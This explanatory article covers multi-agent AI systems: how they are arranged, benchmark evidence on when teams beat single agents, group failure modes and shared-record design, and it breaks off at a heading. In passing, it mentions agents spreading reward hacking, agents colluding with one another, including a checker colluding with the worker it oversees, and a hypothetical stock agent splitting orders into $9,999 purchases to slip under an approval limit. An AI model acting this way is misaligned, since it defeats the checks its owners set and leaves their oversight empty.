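# Multi-agent AI systems: what dividing the work gains, how failures spread, and how to design for both

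## What multi-agent AI systems are and how a group can fail

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages or share files while they work on a task. People build such groups to write software, search the web, analyse company accounts and run office routines that involve several departments. As with human teams, the purpose is to split a job, give each part to a member equipped for it, and have one member check another's work. Mistakes also spread through the messages and files that the agents share, so a group can fail in ways that none of its members would fail alone.

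### Agents and their contexts

An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. By itself, a language model takes in text and produces text. Software around the model turns some of that output into actions, such as searching the web, running a command or editing a file, and feeds the result back so the model can choose its next action. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code fit the definition in *The End of Code Review* (2026), in which the model reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, consults documentation, and repeats until it reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition.

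At each step, an agent decides what to do based on its context, which is the text given to the model: its instructions, its own earlier steps, and any messages from others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compare single agents with teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, and write the loop as $h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$. The history $h$ begins as the task description, and each round appends the agent's action $a$ and the observation $o$ that came back. A context has a maximum length, measured in tokens, the units of text that models read and write and that providers usually charge for. When the history exceeds that length, the software shortens it.

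A single agent's history holds everything it has done, until parts of that history are cut. In a team, a second agent knows only what others send it, and a message is nearly always shorter than the history behind it. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss of information a coordination tax.

An agent that rereads and corrects its own work is still one agent, because a single loop makes all the decisions. A chain of model calls whose order a programmer set in advance contains no agents, strictly speaking, because nothing in it chooses the next step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) also distinguish such chains from agents in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, but they add that errors spread through these chains much as they do through teams of agents.

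### Five ways to arrange the work

Suppose 240 research papers each report a trial of the same sleeping pill. The task is to extract the average gain in sleep from each paper, in minutes per night, and combine the numbers into a conclusion. One agent could read all the papers in sequence, but its context would fill up with papers it had already finished. Alternatively, twelve agents could read twenty papers each.

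In a system of twelve agents, someone has to decide which agents may send work or messages to which others. That decision is the system's arrangement, which the research literature calls its "topology" or "architecture". Kim and colleagues compare five arrangements. Two of them have a central orchestrator, an agent that splits the task, hands out the parts and assembles the results.

| Arrangement | Who sends to whom | The 240 papers | Model calls, roughly |
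|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody; one loop does everything | One agent reads all the papers and writes the conclusion | $k$ |
| Independent | Each agent sends its result to a collector and sees nobody else's work | Twelve agents read twenty papers each, and the collector joins the twelve lists | $nk + 1$ |
| Centralised | Workers exchange messages with an orchestrator only | The orchestrator assigns papers, queries odd numbers and writes the conclusion | $rnk + r$ |
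| Decentralised | Every agent sends to every other agent | The twelve share their numbers and discuss them until they agree | $dnk + 1$ |
| Hybrid | Workers report to an orchestrator and may also message some of each other | As in the centralised team, but two agents with papers from the same laboratory compare notes | $rnk + r + p$ |

Here $k$ is the number of steps an agent takes, $n$ the number of workers, $r$ the number of rounds the orchestrator runs, $d$ the number of rounds of discussion, and $p$ the number of rounds of direct messages between workers. The formulas show how the number of calls grows, but they can't be used to compare costs directly, because an agent with all 240 papers needs a far larger $k$ than a worker with twenty.

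Kim and colleagues chose the five to isolate the effects of different features. In their independent team, a collector joins the outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote, so any gain must come from parallel work. In the decentralised team, the agents also communicate with each other as equals. In the centralised team, one agent can inspect results before the others use them. The hybrid team combines both features.

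These distinctions are less clear in real systems, most often because of a shared record, which is any file, database, forum or code repository that several agents read and write. If the twelve "independent" agents enter their numbers in a spreadsheet they can all see, they are no longer independent, even if the system diagram shows them as separate.

### Where the gain comes from

Parallel work is the simplest source of gain. Twelve agents reading papers at once can finish in about a twelfth of the time one agent would need, if no paper has to be read before another.

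All twelve agents may run on the same model and still specialise, because they differ in their instructions, tools and context. A reading agent might have software for extracting tables from documents and a page of rules about units. The agent that combines the results might have a statistics program and a context containing 240 numbers but none of the papers. Each has less irrelevant material to deal with than one agent doing both jobs would.

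The remaining source of gain is a checker, which is an agent, program or person that accepts or rejects work before others use it. In the sleeping-pill task, a checker could open the paper and look for the number itself. This helps only to the extent that the checker's mistakes differ from the worker's. If both misread the same kind of table, they have correlated errors, and the second reading adds work and false confidence.

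The benefit of using multiple agents depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues measured performance ranging from 81% better than a single agent's to 70% worse.

### Where the idea came from

Adam Smith set out the economic case for dividing work in 1776, in the chapter *Of the Division of Labor* in *The Wealth of Nations*. Ten men in a small pin factory who split the work into separate operations made upwards of 48,000 pins a day, where each alone might not have made twenty. Smith gave three causes: practice at one operation, time saved in not switching between jobs, and the invention of machines by people who attend to one thing. An agent with a single task benefits from an uncluttered context, much as Smith's workers benefited from not switching jobs. Practice carries over less well, since copies of one model all start with the same skill. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred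 Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he called this an oversimplification. Newcomers need teaching, and if every part of a job needs coordinating with every other part, $n$ workers have $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to coordinate. For twelve agents, that makes 66 pairs in a decentralised team, compared with twelve links in a centralised one.

Teams of language-model agents became a research subject in 2023. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) had two agents play roles, such as a stock trader who gives instructions and a Python programmer who carries them out. A human supplied only the idea and the roles. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulated a software company in which a pair of agents handled each subtask of design, coding and testing. Each phase passed on only its finished solutions, so that the next pair was not overloaded with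 old conversation. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) gave agents five job roles, from product manager to tester, and made them hand over documents in fixed formats. They argued that free conversation distorts information, as in the children's game of telephone. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is a general toolkit for building agents that converse.

The models behind those teams are long out of date, but their problems are still familiar. Li and colleagues saw agents swap roles, repeat instructions to each other and send messages endlessly in preliminary trials. Hong and colleagues started from the problem that false statements cascade when a designer simply chains models together.

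### Four ways a group fails

A *loop* is activity that continues without bringing the task nearer to completion. For example, a checker sends a number back and asks the reading agent to confirm it. The reading agent confirms it and asks whether anything else is needed, the checker asks for confirmation again, and the exchange continues until the budget runs out. This loop depends on the return path from checker to worker, which the checker also needs to ask for corrections. In AutoGen, as Wu and colleagues describe it, an agent that receives a message automatically replies to the sender unless a stopping condition holds, so two agents with a badly written condition can keep replying to each other indefinitely.

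In an *echo chamber*, agents agree because they have read each other's answers, not because they have separate evidence. Suppose three agents read the same paper, and one posts a gain of 21 minutes where the table has 12. The other two had noted 12, but they change their figures to match the post, and the team records a unanimous 21. The same exchange of answers also lets an agent that has misread a table learn of its mistake from one that read it correctly.

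*Collapse* is a sudden loss of variety, resources or cooperation because many agents make the same choice at once. Suppose all twelve agents start downloading from one publisher in the same minute, and the publisher blocks the shared account that gives them access to every paper. None of them can then read anything, though one agent making the same requests one after another might have caused no trouble. Running copies of one model is an easy way to get parallel work, but the copies choose alike because they are the same model.

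A *cascade* is an error or a behaviour that passes from agent to agent and grows on the way. Suppose a reading agent mistakenly copies the result for a double dose in a trial with elderly patients. The agent that combines the numbers then reports that the pill works unusually well in the elderly, and the agent that writes the conclusion recommends it for them. The error spreads because agents hand their results to one another, which is also what lets each agent specialise in its own step. Reid and colleagues describe an invented case in which a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent then rush-orders materials for that quantity, a planning agent reorganises the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. Agents can also spread habits such as reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing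 the work.

Removing the connection between agents would prevent each of these failures, but it would also remove the connection's benefit. A designer therefore has to control what passes between agents and when, which is harder than using fewer connections.

### Two ways of sorting the failures

The four failures above are described as an observer would see them. Two reports from 2025 classify failures differently, and the choice of classification affects what people look for.

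*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses goals to distinguish three kinds of failure. Collusion is cooperation between agents that people do not want. When people do want the agents to cooperate and they fail to, the failure is miscoordination if the agents have the same goal, and conflict if their goals are different but overlap. Conflict covers any outcome that the agents could have improved for one of them without making another worse off, so it includes agents exhausting a common resource, even if none of them attacked another.

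In their experiment on miscoordination, specialisation caused the failure. The researchers trained one model on the American rule that drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling to the left, then put the two on the same road. Versions without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialists failed in 31 of 40. Because the researchers deliberately chose conflicting rules, the result doesn't estimate how often such failures happen, but it does show that two agents can each follow their own rule competently and still fail to coordinate.

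Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating, but think conflict and collusion may get worse. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes further, treating miscoordination as a technical fault that common standards and better error handling can fix, and conflict and collusion as products of incentives, which safety training will not remove. That argument assumes agents that maximise a utility function, a fixed score for outcomes. Language-model agents fit this assumption only loosely, so the paper's word "inevitably" seems too strong. Checking what each agent's instructions reward is still good practical advice when two agents work against each other.

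However, this scheme is rather coarse for a team with one owner and one task. All twelve agents in the sleeping-pill team have the same goal, so most of what can go wrong is either miscoordination or outside the three headings. Hammond and colleagues set aside failures that come from incompetence or vulnerability, and discuss them under seven "risk factors". Cascades appear there, under network effects, as do the correlated failures of similar agents. Collusion is still a concern for such a team, since a checker is useful only while it does not collude with the worker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes the same point about safety methods that use one AI system to oversee another.

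The Gradient Institute's guide covers only agents that a single organisation controls, and Reid and colleagues start from mechanisms. They list six failure modes:

- cascading reliability failures, in which one agent's unpredictable lapse becomes another's input;
- inter-agent communication failures, which include lost information, misread messages and conversational loops;
- monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same cases;
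- conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors;
- deficient theory of mind, in which an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what others know or intend to do;
- mixed motive dynamics, in which agents that each pursue their own target produce a bad result for the organisation.

All three of Hammond and colleagues' categories fit inside the last of these. Reid and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical retail company whose two agents have different goals despite having the same owner. One is told to keep shelves full and the other to keep cash free. When the cash agent requires approval for any order over $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

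The six modes are closer to what a builder needs, and they match the four failures fairly well. Loops fall under communication, echo chambers under conformity, and cascades under reliability. Collapse falls under two modes, since agents can exhaust a shared resource because they are alike or because each gains by taking more. Neither scheme is based on counts of how often each failure occurs, which MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure types drawn from recorded runs, tries to provide.

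The most useful distinction in the Gradient Institute's list is between conformity and monoculture, because they look identical from outside, as when twelve agents agree on a wrong number. Conformity arises while the agents interact, so hiding their answers from each other until all have committed should prevent it. Monoculture exists before the agents exchange any messages, so copies of one model that misread a table will still agree even if they work separately.

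## Deciding whether to use one agent or several

One agent is easier to build, cheaper to run and simpler to debug than a team, so it is the sensible place to start. Five questions help a designer decide whether to go further:

1. Can agents do the parts separately? If no part needs another part's result until the end, a team may help. If each step depends on the one before, one agent will probably do better.
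2. How good is one agent already? Run it on a sample of the real task. If it succeeds more than about 45% of the time, extra agents tend to cost more than they add.
3. How many tools does the task need? A large number counts against a team, though the evidence for this is weaker.
4. What does a missed error cost? If it costs a lot, add a checker before adding workers.
5. What is the token budget? A team often uses three or four times as many tokens as one agent.

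A task that doesn't split usually settles the matter, whatever the other answers are.

### What Kim and colleagues measured

Most of the evidence on splitting work, single-agent skill and tools comes from a study by Kim and colleagues. They kept prompts and tools identical and varied only the model and the arrangement. Each configuration in the study is one model in one of the five arrangements on one benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule). The earlier version, which they summarised in January 2026, had 180 configurations. A revision added two benchmarks and brought the total to 260. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight on the added benchmarks), and their standard teams had three workers.

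| Benchmark | Task | One agent's success | Teams, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for an entry-level financial analyst | 34.9% | Centralised +80.8%, decentralised +74.5%, hybrid +73.1%, independent +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many websites | 31.8% | Decentralised +9.2%, centralised +0.2%, independent −35% |
| Workbench | Office routines such as email and calendars | 62.9% | Decentralised +5.6%, centralised and hybrid −1.2%, independent −11% |
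| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | Independent +1.7%, centralised −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid −2.1%, centralised −3.1%, decentralised −5.4%, independent −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid −39.1%, decentralised −41.5%, centralised −50.3%, independent −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. On Finance Agent, for example, one agent solved 34.9% of the tasks and a centralised team solved 63.1%. The average change across all benchmarks and arrangements was −0.3%, so asking whether teams beat single agents in general is of little use to someone with a particular task.

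### Why splitting a budget helps one task and ruins another

Kim and colleagues examined the recorded runs to see why finance and crafting had such different results. A single agent makes a diorite wall in PlanCraft in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team split the work among three agents, which researched the recipe, checked the inventory and did the crafting. But the lookup was instantaneous and all the agents could already see the inventory, so only the crafting was necessary. The team spent much of its budget on messages.

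On the Finance Agent benchmark, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, then whatever those suggested, and ran out of turns before it had searched widely enough. In a centralised team, one agent researched regulation and news, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations. None needed to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

A rough formula shows how many more tokens a team needs than a single agent. Let $S$ be the tokens an agent uses to learn the state of the task, $W$ the tokens needed for the work, and $M$ the tokens used for messages. One agent needs $S + W$. A team of $n$ agents that divides the work perfectly needs $nS + W + M$. If the token budget is fixed, the team must do less of the work to make room for the extra $(n-1)S + M$. In PlanCraft, knowing the state of the grid and inventory is most of the task, so $S$ is large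 and every additional agent has to use that many tokens again. In the finance tasks, $S$ covers little more than the question, and $W$ goes to reading documents, which several agents can do at once.

The number of turns in a run grew faster than the number of agents, $n$, roughly as $(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$. Kim and colleagues conclude that with more than three or four agents on a fixed budget, each has too little of the budget left to reason with. That limit depends on the model, though. In a separate test of team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

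The "fixed budget" may not have been the same for single agents and teams. Kim and colleagues report matching the total number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per run. But they also report that centralised teams had nearly the same overall success rate as single agents and only about a third as much success per token, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens in all. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while a centralised team of three workers could take 45. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies of this kind, classes the budgets as only approximately matched. Some of the gain on finance may therefore come from the teams' larger budgets. The losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because the teams did worse despite those larger budgets.

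### How far to trust the 45% rule

The 45% figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. In this formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score on a standardised scale. The effect reaches zero at $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, more agents lower the predicted score. The reasoning behind it is simple enough. If one agent solves 80 tasks in 100, a team can rescue at most 20, but the cost of coordinating falls on all 100, including the ones that were going fine.

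The 45% figure is uncertain. The 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the point where the effect changes sign could be far from 45%. The regression also treats the 260 configurations as independent, though runs on the same benchmark resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the $p$-value of the −0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105, so it was no longer significant by the usual standard. The single agent's score remained a significant predictor of success in general, but that is a weaker claim, because it mostly means that teams also do well on tasks that are easy for one agent.

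The rule did better as a practical test. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark (94%), though each result rests on only 20 tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which seems about right. Workbench is a clear exception, because decentralised teams did slightly better there even though a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

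When Kim and colleagues test the full formula on configurations left out of the fitting, it explains about 37% of the variation in success. Ability, tools and number of agents explain 36% without the coordination measures. Yet the full formula picks the best arrangement for 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 20% for guessing. It can do this while explaining so little of the variation because choosing an arrangement only requires ranking them correctly. If the formula scored all five arrangements 15 points too high on some task, their order would stay the same.

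However, the left-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the 87% is weak evidence of how well the formula would work on a new kind of task. The result may not carry over to new models either. When Kim and colleagues applied the formula to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, but a hybrid team wasn't best for any of them.

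The finding on tools is even less certain. Kim and colleagues found that inefficient coordination did more damage as the number of tools rose, and they suggest that agents on a split token budget have too few tokens left to work through a complicated set of tools. But the six benchmarks provide only six tool counts, from 2 to 16, and the effect is no longer significant after the correction for similar runs. Teams also did not do badly on Workbench, which had the most tools. Every agent had the full set of tools, so the experiment did not test whether giving each worker only the tools it needs would help. A designer could reasonably let the number of tools decide between one agent and several only when other considerations are evenly balanced.

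### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

The search for security flaws is very easy to divide, because an agent that misses a flaw in one file doesn't hinder the search of another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares a coordinated search with an independent one. In the coordinated search, 45 agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own computer, and all of them received the same prompt and shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. In the independent search, the researchers assigned each agent a section of code to search.

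Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens (9.9 per million), and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million (3.2 per million). This threefold difference overstates the advantage of coordination, because the independent agents had been told to look in the core directories, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside them. Counting only flaws in core code, the coordinated agents found roughly 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure, and 21 flaws are too few to conclude much from the remaining difference.

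The rates are close because an agent searching a given piece of code gains little from hearing about flaws elsewhere. The coordinated agents gained mainly from choosing where to look, and they went where flaws were easy to find. They also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped. The researchers could have let the independent agents choose their own targets too, but they didn't, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the forum and how much came from choosing targets.

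The coordinated agents found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. This overlap gives a rough idea of how many flaws there were. If both groups had drawn at random from the same pool of flaws in core code, the standard estimate of the pool's size would be $133 \times 21 / 12$, or about 230, which is more than either group found there. The real number is probably higher, because any two searches tend to find the same easy flaws.

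Running both methods turned up nine flaws that the coordinated agents had missed, and Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary. But finding those nine took 6.5 million tokens. The coordinated agents were still finding flaws at a steady rate, so with the same tokens they would have found about 64 more.

### The case against teams

The best-known argument against using several agents comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of a request for a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, with one agent building the background and another building the bird. The first agent misunderstands and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario, the second builds a bird that doesn't move like the one in the game, and a third has to combine the two. Showing both agents the original request helps with the misunderstanding,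 but the bird and the background may still clash in style because neither agent can see what the other is deciding.

Yan concludes from this that agents should share their full histories with each other, not just messages, and that agents acting separately will make conflicting decisions, because every action involves decisions that nobody has written down. Yan recommends having one agent work through the task in sequence, with a second model to compress the history if it gets too long. The essay contains no measurements, so the strength of its argument depends on how typical its example is. The example seems fairly typical of software, where almost every part has to fit several others.

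In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and five team designs the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Each question required finding several facts in sequence, such as who directed a certain film and then where that director was born. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across models and question sets, and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the best team design was within half a percentage point of the single agent, which also used fewer tokens. Teams were ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for either to reason usefully.

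Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that a team derives from $C$. A result from information theory called the data processing inequality guarantees that

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, a summary of a paper can't reveal more about the trial than the paper did. An agent with the full context can therefore do at least as well as a team working from messages.

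The guarantee assumes that the agent uses its context perfectly, which real models don't do. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the context. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% a team that worked in steps was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences didn't reverse the order. The guarantee also assumes that all the information is there at the start. A team that searches the web can collect documents that would not have fit in $C$, and the inequality doesn't cover that case.

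Other studies give the single agent the same opportunities as the team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that many researchers compare a team with one answer from one model, when they could have had that model answer several times and taken a vote. In one set of experiments in the audit, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. A simple vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The debate therefore appeared to gain 4.5 points over a single answer, but it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points compared with the vote and took more computation. Across the audit, 53 of 123 apparent gains disappeared when teams were compared with repeated answers from one model.

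*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests whether separate agents are needed. In one experiment, a single agent carried out every step of a programming workflow in one continuous conversation and solved 90.5% of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark. With a separate model call for each step, the workflow solved 86.8%. In a second workflow, there was almost no difference between the two approaches.

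Teams may also take in more information than a single agent, because they run more searches and have more context windows to read with. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, controlled for this by having five arrangements forecast 100 real events with the same model and tools, and with web search switched off. No two arrangements differed significantly in accuracy after correction for the number of comparisons. A test with 100 questions can only detect large differences, so smaller ones may exist.

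### What the extra tokens buy

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, a day after Yan's essay, describes a team of agents that its builders found worthwhile. A lead agent plans the research and directs several others to search the web at the same time. On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and didn't find the answer.

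By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses about 15 times as many, so the team uses nearly four times as many as the agent. Anthropic says teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On a test of finding obscure facts, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% figure therefore compares a team with an agent that uses far fewer tokens, which is what the critics object to.

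Still, a single agent may not be able to make good use of four times as many tokens, because its context fills up and its searches take too long. If a team is the only practical way to use a larger budget, a buyer who wants the answer will care little whether the gain comes from coordination or from spending. Running searches in parallel also cut research time by up to 90%. The critics' results matter most for questions where there is a cheaper alternative to a team, such as having one model answer five times and taking the most common answer.

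Anthropic's developers also found that agents are bad at judging how much effort a question needs, and early versions started 50 agents for simple queries. They now write limits into the lead agent's instructions: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten agents for complex research. This is a good habit for any team because it lets them choose between one agent and several for each request, rather than once for the whole system.

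The two companies disagree less than the timing suggests. Anthropic says that most coding tasks are a poor fit for teams because the parts depend on each other, although it does count many complex tools as a reason to use a team, contrary to Kim and colleagues. Yan accepts extra agents that only answer questions. By April 2026, Cognition was using teams in which many agents could read and advise but only one could write (Yan, 2026, *Multi-Agents*). Yan still considers free-form swarms of negotiating agents mostly a distraction.

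Cognition uses a second agent to catch errors in the code that Devin, its coding agent, writes. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe, though Cognition, which sells the reviewer, gives no count of false alarms. Adding a reviewer takes fewer resources than running a team of workers, and it works best when the reviewer knows nothing of the coding agent's history. This is an exception to Yan's own principle of sharing everything. A reviewer with an empty context has less to distract it and has to work out what the code does by reading it. Adding workers without a checker can increase errors. By one of Kim and colleagues' measures, errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator.

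### Whether stronger models still need teams

If the 45% rule is roughly right, better models should make teams less useful, because single agents will pass the threshold on more tasks. Tran and Kiela also found no sign that teams do comparatively better with newer models. They ran a series of Gemini models on the same questions, and with each model the single agent matched or slightly beat the team that worked in steps.

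*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, makes the opposite prediction. At the time, most teams relied on instructions written by people, not on models trained to coordinate. Epoch AI expected companies to start training models for this, and expected parallel work to become more valuable as agents took on longer tasks. The prediction depends heavily on Epoch AI's belief that most economically important tasks can be split into parts that share little context, but it offered no measurements to support this.

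Some evidence supports Epoch AI's view. Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents build a computer game. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of code changes but merged few. Those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by avoiding files that other agents were editing. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their work. All the games were bad, so better coordination had not yet produced a better result.

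Kim and colleagues' tests of newer models on BrowseComp-Plus fit both views. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone, right at the threshold, and its best team scored only 48%. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% alone to 50% in a team, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The Gemini gains are larger than those of older models on the same benchmark, but both Gemini models were weaker than GPT-5.2 on their own.

On any fixed task, a team's advantage over a single agent probably shrinks as models improve. But people then hand over larger tasks, on which a single agent again runs short of time or context, so I don't think this evidence supports predicting either a steady rise or a steady fall in that advantage. A designer should compare one agent with several again for each new model, and should try a better model before a bigger team. Anthropic found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than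 doubling the older model's token budget did.

### The sleeping-pill task

The 240 papers are easy to divide among agents, but it is less obvious that reading them takes twelve. Suppose each paper takes 10,000 tokens and the model processes its whole context once per paper. An agent that kept every paper in its context would process about 289 million tokens, if the context could hold them at all. Twelve agents with twenty papers each would process about 25 million. But a single agent whose software removes each paper after recording the number would process only 2.4 million, and it should read just as accurately as the twelve. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which narrows the gaps in price. If the twelve also clear their contexts, they process about as many tokens as the single agent but finish sooner, so the choice depends on the deadline and hardly at all on the token budget.

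The designer should first try one agent on twenty papers that a person has already read. Even if the agent gets 95% of the numbers right, the 45% rule is a poor reason to avoid a team here, because Kim and colleagues tested teams whose members worked on the same problem, while agents reading different papers have almost nothing to coordinate. Tool use isn't a reason to avoid a team either, since each agent needs little more than a program for extracting tables.

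One agent, however, should combine all the numbers, because the decisions involved affect each other. It has to decide which trials are comparable, what to do about double doses and how much weight a small trial deserves. If one agent wrote about elderly patients and another about everyone else, one might include the double doses and the other leave them out, much as in Yan's example of the bird and its background. In Anthropic's tests of groups whose members each held only some of the facts, groups of four agents chose the right option in 17% to 36% of cases with most models, and in about 85% with the best one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. One agent can hold all the facts here, because 240 numbers with a line of notes each fit easily into one context.

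The harm from a missed error also differs between the two stages. If a reader records 21 minutes instead of 12, the simple average of 240 trials changes by less than three seconds. If the shared instructions have hours where they should have minutes, every reader may repeat the mistake. A bad decision in the synthesis can change the conclusion. The money for checking should therefore go first to a trial run of the instructions, and then to a checker that receives the finished conclusion, the table of numbers and the papers, but none of the synthesising agent's reasoning.

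## Dividing the work and giving agents shared records

The 240 papers on the sleeping pill come already divided. With most large jobs, the designer has to decide where to cut, and the best place is where decisions on one side matter least to the other. In a software project, one agent might take everything that touches the database and another everything the user sees, with an agreed list of requests between the two. Four written records then let agents work without constant messages:

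- an interface for each part, which specifies what the part receives and what it must deliver;
- an owner for each file, who alone may change it;
- a claim on each task, which an agent makes before starting;
- a list of finished work, with a pointer to each result and the name of whoever checked it.

For the sleeping pill, the interface could be one row per paper, giving the dose, the patients' age group, the extra minutes of sleep per night and the page where that number appears. Without a column for dose, the agent that combines the numbers couldn't notice a double dose. Each reader would write its rows to its own file instead of a shared spreadsheet, so it wouldn't see the others' numbers. A program would join the twelve files at the end.

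If two agents check the list at the same moment, they may both see that paper 31 is unclaimed and start on it. Copies of one model are especially likely to pick the same paper. A database prevents this with a conditional update, such as "make agent 7 the owner of paper 31 if it has no owner". The first update succeeds, the second fails, and the agent that sent the second picks another paper. Claims should also expire, so that another agent can take over a paper if its owner crashes. This works only if agents respect each other's claims, which agents with contradictory instructions may not do.

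However well the designer sets this up, dependencies limit the speed. Let $W$ be the time all the parts take together, $n$ the number of agents, and $L$ the length of the longest chain of parts in which each must wait for the one before. The time to finish is then

$$T \ge \max(W/n,\; L).$$

At ten minutes a paper, one agent needs 40 hours for the 240 papers and twelve agents need 3 hours and 20 minutes. Here $L$ is ten minutes, but in most projects it is much longer. A precise interface shortens $L$ because an agent can start work once it knows what the other parts will deliver, before those parts exist.

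### The first Fermat proof

The largest worked example is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any integer $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Formalising it means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including those a human author would skip. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a human project to do this, with five years of funding.

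Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, describes how dozens of agents formalised a proof of the theorem in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher occasionally told them what to prioritise. Buzzard points out in *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, that the agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, so they had a known proof to divide up.

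Several early attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped coordinating well. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, adds that they lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. The team succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph linking each theorem statement to the smaller statements its proof relies on. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones or look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. Agents therefore didn't have to remember the state of the project, which matters when a run lasts for days and the software keeps shortening each agent's context.

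The platform also stored a plain-language description of every statement, so that agents could search for an existing theorem before writing a new one. It kept statements and proofs in separate files. Lean normally recompiles everything that depends on a changed file, even if only a proof has changed. With the statement in its own file, agents can change a proof without causing other files to recompile.

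Anthropic credits the platform with fixing the problem. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison, not a controlled experiment, but the remedy closely matches the failure.

### Why proofs divide so well

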